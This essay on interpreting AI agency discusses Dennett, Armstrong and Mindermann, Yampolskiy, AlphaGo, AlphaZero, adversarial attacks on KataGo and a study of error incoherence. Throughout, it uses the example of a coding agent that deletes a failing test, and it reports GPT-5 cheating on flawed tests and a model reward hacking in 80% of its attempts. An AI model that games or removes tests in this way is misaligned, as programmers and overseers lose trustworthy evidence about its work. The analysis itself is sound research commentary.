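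Dennett's opponent might protest that he could never use such a rule. Writing it out would take an entry for every possible position, and List concedes that if we have to state the rule in terms of the program's objective function, we may not have eliminated the idea of choice. The two philosophers are partly answering different questions. Dennett asks what helps a player at the board, while List asks whether an adequate explanation without agency is available. But List also says we may treat a system as an agent if it is too complex for such explanations to be feasible in practice. What is feasible depends on the observer's time and tools, which seems awkward for a realist. List's best answer is that only our *evidence* of agency varies with the observer.

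The coding agent might pass List's test, because the explanation "it believes that nobody will check" covers all the different triggers for a deletion and predicts new ones. If engineers found that the triggers all contained the same odd string of characters, this explanation would no longer have an advantage over one that cites the string.

### Different players, same moves

Several good interpretations may fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show how serious this problem is by separating what a person wants from how they pursue it. A *reward function* R gives a number to each possible action in each situation. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, which specifies the action the person takes in each situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) is the person's actual policy.

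Chess gives a simple example. In each of two positions, a player's knight is pinned, meaning that if it moves, the opponent can take the queen behind it. Moving the knight would win a pawn but lose the queen. Let W be the reward function of someone who wants to win, with +1 for leaving the knight where it is and −1 for moving it. The player moves the knight both times. At least three interpretations fit:

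- The player is rational and wants to lose. The reward function is −W, so moving the knight is worth +1, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The player is perverse and wants to win. The reward function is W, but the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- The player wants to win but misses pins. The reward function is W, and the planner picks what would be the best action if there were no pins. Without the pin, moving the knight simply wins a pawn.

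In a third position, there are no pins and the player can take an undefended rook. W gives +1 for taking the rook and −1 for leaving it, and the player takes it.

| Interpretation | First pin | Second pin | Undefended rook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants to lose | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Perverse, wants to win | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Wants to win, misses pins | Fits | Fits | Fits |

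The new evidence seems to settle the matter, but we can reverse both halves of the surviving interpretation. Let −p be a planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R. If p is the planner that misses pins, then

(−p)(−W) = p(−(−W)) = p(W)

So a player who wants to lose, and who pursues goals backwards while missing pins, makes exactly the same moves in every possible position.

Other pairs fit too. We could give a reward of 1 to whatever the player actually does and 0 to everything else, in which case a perfectly rational planner makes every blunder on purpose. Or we could give every action a reward of 0, so that the player wants nothing, and use a planner that produces the player's moves whatever the reward. In general, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Watching for longer does not help,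 because the result holds even if the observer knows what the player would do in every situation.

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into a pair describing the player who blunders on purpose or the player who wants nothing, so these artificial pairs are never much more complex than the simplest one. Reversing the true pair only adds two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish it from its opposite either.

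The true pair may be much more complex. An accurate account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias, including why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this greater complexity as a conjecture, and they admit that the results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair had the shortest description. In the chess example, "wants to win but misses pins" is already short. It might be simpler than the alternatives, but only by a few symbols, which is weak evidence about what anyone wants.

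To break the tie, an observer needs assumptions about goals or rationality that do not come from the observations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Three would be enough for the chess player: it cares about the result, it cares in the same way in every position, and it usually picks moves that serve its goal. Over the three positions above, the last assumption would suggest that the player wants to lose, because two of the moves were bad. But over a season of games in which few positions depend on a pin, the same assumption would suggest that the player wants to win. This supports Davidson's claim that we can identify an error only against a background of sensible behaviour.

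Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions, because they often agree about one another's wants and mistakes. But this agreement is incomplete. They cite a study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which of two choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

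An observer has even less evidence for interpreting an AI system. The deleted test is consistent with an agent that skilfully pursues a clean test run, or with one that wants a working program but misjudges which tests matter. We might assume that a human programmer wants the program to work, because programmers usually do, but we have no comparable experience of what language models want, if they want anything.

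### Beliefs, desires and language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether the models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They think there is strong evidence of representation. For example, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. A separate program could then read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act, which a map, for example, lacks even though it represents a city.

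Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents provide striking evidence of such dispositions. These agents divide a task into steps, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. An interpretivist would naturally describe them as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's request and an intention to follow the plan.

There are also reasons for doubt. Users specify the agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Neither point seems decisive, since an employee can adopt a manager's goal and a person with amnesia can still want things. A more serious worry is that training may produce only a collection of prompt-dependent tendencies rather than a coherent set of goals.

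Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing a single goal by various means. But such changes in behaviour do not always count against rationality. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test, it cheated far less, but the instruction gave it a new reason to stop. A change in behaviour is stronger evidence against rationality when the new wording has no bearing on what the agent ought to do.

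One reply to the problem of instability is that each session creates a new agent. The agent in a chess session wants to win, and the agent in a poetry session has no interest in chess. This view is coherent, but it leaves less behaviour from which to interpret each agent, which makes it harder to tell a mistake from an unusual goal. The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the variation, and that what the model says does not always match what it believes. This reply faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because almost any output could be an attempt to please someone. To test it, we would need to specify in advance what pleases the user and find cases where pleasing the user conflicts with other likely goals.

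Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They suggest testing whether models keep to their plans in games when researchers vary the prompt.

### Is interpretivism too generous?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that any system with outputs can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could be described as having the goal of doing so. A rock could be described as having the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

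An interpretivist can reply that most of these interpretations are bad. According to List, Dennett required that the intentional stance predict a system "usefully and voluminously". Attributing a goal to the rock does not help us predict anything that we could not predict from the slope.

Ned Block's example is harder to dismiss. He imagines a machine with a vast table of sensible replies to every possible conversation of a certain length. The machine would be highly predictable from the intentional stance, yet it would only look up entries. One reply is that the table would have too many entries to exist. That may be true, but it does not explain why the machine would lack beliefs if it did exist. The natural explanation is that beliefs depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and an interpretivist who accepts this concedes a good deal to the realist.

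### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that we can measure agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices about what to count. They adapt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each involves such a choice.

1. The system has a boundary. Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing. An engineer can likewise put the random number generator inside or outside a learning system.
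2. The system is the source of its actions. Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.
3. The system has a goal. Ruling out the rock's goals requires some principle about which goals are meaningful.
4. The system adapts to its inputs. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

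In the case of the deleted test, it matters whether the coding agent includes its tools. Suppose an editing tool empties a file that it should have saved. If the tool is part of the agent, then part of the agent malfunctioned, but if the agent is only the language model, it may have acted sensibly while a tool in its environment failed. Engineers can agree about every event and still draw the agent's boundary in different places, so they need to say which system they mean before they argue about whether it was irrational.

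Once someone has specified a boundary and a meaning for "adaptive", every observer should reach the same answer about whether a system is an agent, so agency is not merely a matter of opinion. Similarly, a passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, whatever anyone thinks. Some of the examples also seem to involve the meaning of words more than the nature of agency. If "adaptive" can mean two things, a system can be adaptive in one sense and not in the other without its agency depending on anyone's point of view.

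Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open whether some principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness, could justify choosing one frame over another. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not yet given a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof.

### What is inside

Realists such as Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right role in producing behaviour. On their view, two systems could behave identically while only one had beliefs. Block's table would lack beliefs because it has no such states.

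On Dretske's account, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a state carries the information that something is so if, under suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. No state can then carry false information, so Dretske needed a way to allow for false beliefs. He proposed that a state represents whatever it carried information about while the subject was learning to use it. Suppose that during training, a certain internal state of a coding agent occurred only when the reviewer was away. Later, an outdated calendar entry triggers the state while the reviewer is at her desk. The state still represents her as away, so the agent has a false belief, not merely a malfunction. Few states of a language model are likely to make anything certain, but other philosophers require only that a state make something more probable.

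Dretske later added that a belief must control behaviour because of what it represents. The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about temperature, but it turns on the heating because an engineer connected it that way. Dretske thought that behaviour has a reason in the full sense only when learning has connected the internal state to the behaviour. Training by reward may be this kind of learning.

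Realism offers a way to choose between interpretations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She might want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when they were high or low. This would reveal what she wanted, provided that labels in the code such as "chance of winning" meant what they seemed to mean.

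Goldstein and Levinstein think that realists will find it easier than interpretivists to answer whether language models have minds, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. But they add that an internal state might not be a belief if it did not guide behaviour stably across different prompts. Dennett's chess program is also a hard case for realists. It tends to bring its queen out early, and saying that it thinks it should is a good way to predict its behaviour, though no single part of the program represents that thought. A realist can deny that the program has the belief, or can move closer to Dennett's view by allowing that some beliefs exist only in the way other states interact.

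Anyone who examines a system's internal states must still interpret them by deciding what they represent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson denied that any strict laws connect mental states with physical ones. If he was right, no fixed set of rules could translate patterns in a network into beliefs. If an engineer labels one pattern "the reviewer is away", she must justify the label by checking that the pattern usually occurs when the agent has evidence that the reviewer is away, and that it leads to actions that would make sense if that were true. She is then relying on the same assumption of rationality that Davidson thought we need to understand a person.

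## The view that AI systems can have reasons humans cannot follow

An engineer can label a pattern in a network "the reviewer is away" only because she already understands that idea. Other patterns may not match any idea that people have. If one of those patterns led the coding agent to delete the failing test, the agent may have had a good reason that no programmer could recognise. The deletion would then look irrational only because of the limits of the programmer's understanding. Chess beginners are in a similar position when they watch a grandmaster give up a rook for no reason they can see.

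Any blunder can be defended by appealing to reasons humans cannot follow, just as a bad chess player can claim that losing a rook was part of a plan. To be useful, the view needs a clear account of what makes a reason impossible for humans to follow, and some way to tell a decision made for such a reason from a bad one.

### Hidden, too long or foreign

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which go through far more steps than a scientist could check. Because opacity is relative to a person and a time, a process may be opaque to a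 programmer but not to her colleague, and it may later stop being opaque to her.

He defined opacity as a property of processes, and an opaque process can still produce a decision with an obvious reason. Few people know how a calculator's circuits multiply, but nobody is puzzled when it shows 56 for 7 times 8. So the fact that nobody can read a neural network does not show that humans cannot follow its reasons.

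Some reasons are merely hidden. The coding agent may have deleted the test because a file that the programmer never opened lists the tested feature as discontinued. She will understand the deletion once someone shows her the file.

Other reasons are too long for a person to follow in full. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They needed a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements. Mathematicians understand the proof's overall strategy, but nobody takes in the whole proof.

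A reason may also depend on a concept that people lack. A doctor in 1700 might have noticed that a mould cleared up an infection, but he could not have followed the explanation that the mould stops bacteria from building cell walls. He could presumably have learned the missing biology. The boldest versions of the view claim that AI systems will have concepts that no human could ever learn, which would be a much greater obstacle to following their reasons.

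### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any human, will make some decisions that nobody can ever explain. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it.

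His main example is a network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and every weight would help nobody. An explanation that named only the one or two most important facts would be easy to understand but inaccurate, he says, because the others also contributed and might have changed the decision.

In a simplified case, the network adds up points for each fact about an applicant and approves the loan if the total is above zero. One applicant gets −4 for income, −3 for debt and +5 for everything else, so her total is −2 and the network refuses. Another applicant with the same income and debt gets +8 for everything else, so the total is +1 and the network approves. Yampolskiy is right that income and debt alone do not determine the decision. But the bank could tell the first applicant that income and debt counted 7 points against her and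 everything else counted 5 points in her favour. That explanation is short and accurate, though incomplete. Yampolskiy treats leaving something out as a kind of inaccuracy, but by that standard almost no explanation is accurate. In a real network the facts interact, so it may not be possible to give each one its own points. Even then, the bank could run the network again with a smaller debt and truthfully report whether the answer changed.

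He also compares explanation to compression. The data and model behind a decision amount to a long string of binary digits, and he argues that explaining the decision means shortening this string without losing relevant information. Some strings cannot be shortened, because there are 2^N strings of N digits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no method can give each string its own shorter code. For example, there are eight strings of three digits and only seven shorter codes.

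The counting argument is mathematically correct, and it also implies that most strings can hardly be shortened at all. But it doesn't establish whether any actual decision is incompressible, because most strings have no pattern, whereas training fits a network to patterns in its data. Yampolskiy adds that a system limited to explainable decisions would not make the best ones. This follows only if some of the best decisions are unexplainable, which is the point in dispute.

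Yampolskiy also argues from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and a mechanical way of recognising its axioms, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. If we match decisions with statements and explanations with proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. Yampolskiy concedes that the matching need not preserve meaning, which seems to defeat the argument. We could match a refused loan with an unprovable statement about numbers and learn nothing about the loan. Also, when a program finishes a calculation, the record of its steps is a proof that it gives that output for that input. At most, Gödel's theorem could mean that we cannot prove the decision was right.

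However, the record may be extremely long, and Yampolskiy's argument is stronger here. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person checking one operation per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to check a single token. Yampolskiy points out that engineers could in principle convert a network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. If no shorter description explained the network's behavior, its reasons would be too long for a person to survey. But a shorter description often exists. For example, nobody could survey the firing of every neuron in the man under the tree, but we can still explain that he is there to keep dry.

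Yampolskiy's last main argument is that humans may not be intelligent enough to follow an AI system's reasons. He predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ compares people with one another, so it is a poor measure of how hard a concept is. His comparison with children is better. A parent tells a five-year-old that a seed from daddy joins an egg from mummy, because the child could not follow an explanation involving DNA. The child will grow up and learn the rest, but adults may never catch up with a superintelligent system. This is possible, since other animals cannot understand some concepts that humans can, but it does not prove that explanation is impossible. Yampolskiy's own example of an ideal explanation is encouraging. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve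 moves, which would be accurate, far from trivial and intelligible to any decent player.

### Move 37

The most famous decision of this kind came from AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations with the help of two neural networks, one that suggested moves and one that predicted the winner. It learned from thousands of expert human games and then from games against versions of itself. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

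On the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that players use a shoulder hit to press the opponent's stones down towards the edge, but this one looked wrong because it seemed to give Lee territory instead of limiting it. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator said he thought it was "an original move" and double-checked his screens for an error.

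Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance that a human player would choose the move at 1 in 10,000. This was the system's own estimate, and it measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. It also suggests that AlphaGo was not simply imitating its human examples, since the rest of the system favoured a move that a human would almost never play.

Later judgements of the move have been favourable to varying degrees. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. Go Magic credits the move with connecting distant parts of the board, supporting several weak groups and preparing attacks. Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. But one amateur analysis with KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo, found that the move was very good but not the best available, and that it hardly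 changed AlphaGo's chances of winning.

If Go Magic's account is right, the reason for move 37 was hidden at first, but humans could understand it. Once the game had developed, players could describe what the stone did in ordinary Go vocabulary. Such descriptions deserve some caution, because many stones end up somewhere useful in a long game, and a commentator who knows the result can usually find a purpose for them.

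A victory after a surprising move does not establish that the move was deep, as Lee's own most famous move shows. He was losing the fourth game when he played move 78, which DeepMind also rates as a 1 in 10,000 choice. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Players called the move "God's Touch", but Go Magic reports that by the standards of modern programs it should not have worked, because AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it.

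### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, so it could have developed concepts that humans lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, v, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position. For each concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had rejected. They looked for a v that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step, or a lower score at every step if the plan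 was to avoid something. Of the lists that met this requirement, they picked the one whose entries' absolute values had the smallest sum, which tends to leave only a few entries far from zero.

Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating that concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest, because those concepts could be built at least as well from patterns in human games as from patterns in AlphaZero's games.

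Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

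All four improved, three of them from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 to 7 out of 16. (The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points listed beside it fits 16.) Together they solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it. Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

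In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Although this detour looks like a waste of time, the pawn advance left Black's king exposed, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

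A grandmaster could understand the reason for this plan once he saw the continuation. But Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the plan has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept, and they suspect that a truly new concept might need a new word. A player may be able to learn such a concept from examples without being able to define it, much as people learn to recognise faces.

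This is good evidence that some of AlphaZero's reasons were unfamiliar rather than impossible to follow, but the study was very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The lesson may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. When the researchers taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, training on a concept worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The result also provides little evidence about concepts that nobody can learn, because the filters kept only those that another network had learned from examples. Finally, the pupils were world champions, and the same ideas may be permanently beyond most chess players.

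Other studies of chess networks have reached different conclusions. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human concepts from the network's internal activity, although nothing in its training encouraged it to think like a person. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". That may be right, but a failure to find human concepts in a layer does not show that it contains alien ones.

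### Blunders that looked deep

Someone who has learned to trust AlphaGo's move 37 can misjudge other Go programs. KataGo plays far better than any human, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to beat it with rather poor Go. The researchers trained a second program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses, and this program can beat KataGo despite being weak enough to lose to amateurs.

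In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to enclose a small group with a large ring of its own stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere, as if the ring were safe, until it is too late to save it. The attack could still succeed even when KataGo searched with ten million visits per move, where a visit is roughly one look at a possible continuation. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

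KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, adding positions from such attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary still won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another adversary won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, even with 65,536 visits per move. These win rates are lower than the original attack's, so the training probably helped. But a human could easily have handled all the shapes that KataGo misplayed.

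A spectator who knows that KataGo is superhuman and sees it ignore a threat to an enormous group may well assume that the program has seen further than he has, as the commentators on move 37 should have done. In this case he would be wrong, and an ordinary club player who said that the group was about to die would be right. No hidden plan, calculation too long for humans to follow, or concept unknown to them made the move good. A program's general strength is evidence that its odd moves are good, but this evidence is much weaker in positions unlike those it has trained on, and an opponent can create such positions deliberately.

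### Features that people cannot see

Image classifiers, which are networks that label what a picture shows, make errors that are harder to judge. An attacker can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that nobody notices, and a classifier that had labeled it correctly will label it a cat. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. One might naturally conclude that the classifier has made a stupid mistake.

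Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that an image-recognition network may be responding to real evidence when a slight alteration to a picture makes it give the wrong label. They altered thousands of training pictures to produce such mistakes and gave each picture the wrong label that its alteration was meant to produce. To a person, the collection seemed full of errors, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. They then trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the false labels were chosen at random from ten categories, the new network got 63% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every picture of one category the same false label, so that what people could see consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still got 44% right.

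The network could have learned to recognise real cats from pictures of dogs only if the tiny alterations contained patterns also found in real cat photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that classifiers use features useful for prediction but invisible to people. On this view, a fooled classifier is like a sniffer dog that picks out a suitcase on which someone has planted the smell of drugs. The dog reaches a false conclusion from a smell that is usually good evidence, and its handler cannot smell it.

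The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) replied that some of these features may be artefacts, meaning patterns that arise from the way a system processes its data. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, indicates a bright light near the edge of the picture, but it would be a mistake to take it for an object in the scene. We cannot tell from predictive success alone whether a classifier has found a property of cats or a product of its own processing. Buckner thinks that to find out, we need to understand how the patterns arise.

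Ilyas's experiment is evidence against artefacts peculiar to a single network, because a second network could learn from the same alterations. It does not rule out artefacts that many networks share, or that come from how people collected the photographs. Testing whether the features still work with different cameras and different kinds of network could reveal these. Preetum Nakkiran (2019) also constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. So at least some of these errors seem to be plain mistakes, while others come from sensitivity to real patterns that humans miss.

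### Checking success without understanding

Unlike with most odd decisions, we can find out whether an odd move in a game was good without understanding it. Strong players or programs can continue the game many times from the position after the odd move and from the position after a conventional one, and compare the results.

Suppose the odd move wins 60% of the time and the conventional move 50%. If we play n games from each position, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is

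√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/n) = 0.7/√n

The difference of 0.1 is twice as large as this when √n is 14, or n is 196. About 200 games from each position would therefore be fairly convincing, unlike AlphaGo's single victory after move 37. The choice of opponents also matters. Games between two copies of KataGo would be a poor test of whether a ring is safe, because both might misjudge it.

Formal proof offers an even better test. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. If the checker accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, however strange the argument seems. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, but that is usually much easier than following the proof.

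OpenAI provided a large test of this view on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean.

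The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 more manuscripts, and a company representative said it had published about half of the results without full verification. In the first days after the release, International Business Times reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the major claims and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them.

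If a result has a Lean proof, anyone can run the checker on it, even without following the argument. Without such a proof, a mathematician has to read and understand the manuscript, which may be difficult. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports doubts about whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to understand and build on. A proof can therefore be certainly correct but too obscure to teach anyone much.

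Passing a test of this kind shows that a decision was good, but not quite that the system made it for a good reason. A gambler who bets on the right horse may have had no reason to choose it. But luck becomes a poor explanation when a system succeeds repeatedly in new cases, as AlphaZero does. We then have grounds for thinking that something in the system tracks what makes its decisions good, even if we cannot say what it is. People trust one another's ability to recognise faces in the same way, although, as Yampolskiy notes, few can explain how they do it.

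Most decisions do not allow such a test. A bank that refuses a mortgage never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. A manager who closes a factory on a system's advice cannot also keep it open to compare the results, and may wait years to see the effects of closing it. People may also disagree about what counts as success. The rules of chess define winning, but no comparable rule determines how many lost jobs an increase in profit would justify.

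Software falls in between, because a unit test is a more limited version of the check that Lean provides. If a coding agent rewrites a function in a bizarre way and reliable tests still pass, the programmer has some evidence that the agent had a good reason for the change. If the agent deletes a test, she loses the evidence it provided. She could still judge whether the deletion was sensible by comparing the test with the specification, but she would have to understand what the program is supposed to do.

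## The view that many odd decisions are noise

On the noise view, many odd decisions vary from run to run and serve no goal that the system generally pursues. A programmer who wants to know why the coding agent deleted the test can restore the files and give the agent the same task twenty more times. The deletion has a stable cause, such as a goal, a false belief or a habit from training, if it happens every time. If the agent deletes the test once and repairs the bug nineteen times, there may be very little to explain.

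*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) defends this view for failures on hard tasks. It argues that the longer a model works on a task, the more its mistakes vary between attempts, so AI accidents may result from the steady pursuit of a wrong goal less often than people fear. In the paper's example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

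### Bias and variance

Their measure comes from statistics. Suppose the right answer to a question is 1, and a model answers it many times. Call each answer y and the average answer m. The model's error is the average of (1 − y)². Since 1 − y is the same as (1 − m) + (m − y),

(1 − y)² = (1 − m)² + 2(1 − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

The middle term vanishes when we average over the runs, because the differences between the answers and their own average cancel out. This leaves

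Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias² is (1 − m)², the squared distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average of (m − y)², which measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

Incoherence = Variance/Error

It is 0 if every run makes the same error, and 1 if the errors vary between runs but the average answer is right.

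| Ten answers, target 1 | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Five of 1, five of 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nine of 1, one of 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model, in the last row, has the highest incoherence because its single mistake is a departure from what it usually does, which is what incoherence measures. If every answer is either 1 or 0 and the target is 1, incoherence equals the share of right answers. When that share is q, the variance is q(1 − q) and the error is 1 − q, so dividing the variance by the error gives q.

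We can apply this to the task on which METR saw a model reward hack in 80% of its attempts. If an honest attempt counts as 1 and a hack as 0, the incoherence is 0.2. Most of the error was systematic, so noise is a poor explanation of it.

Statisticians normally use the formula to compare many models trained in slightly different ways. Hägele and colleagues applied it to repeated runs of one finished model. The variation came mostly from the random choice of tokens, though in the multiple-choice tests they also varied the sample questions in the prompt. For those tests, they used a version of the formula based on logarithms of probabilities, and they reported similar patterns with a version based on squared differences.

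### What the study found

The experiments date from summer 2025, so they describe models that are now more than a year old. The main ones were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues collected about 30 attempts at each of these tasks:

- GPQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests of advanced science and general knowledge.
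- SWE-Bench, the software-repair benchmark, with passing every unit test as the target.
- Safety questions, for example about whether the model would accept being disconnected.

They also trained their own small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

Their most consistent finding was that error incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer, which held in nearly every setting. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every run, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

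Harder questions take longer, so they also compared runs on the *same* question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although average accuracy was about the same in both groups. This matters because incoherence can rise merely because a model gets more answers right. Suppose one agent always passes the first of two tests and never the second, while another passes each test in half of its runs. Both pass one test on average, but the first agent's incoherence is 0 and the second's is 0.5. When accuracy is equal, as it is here, the agent with higher incoherence is less predictable.

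However, making models reason for longer by raising their reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning is more a sign of difficulty than a cause of scattered errors.

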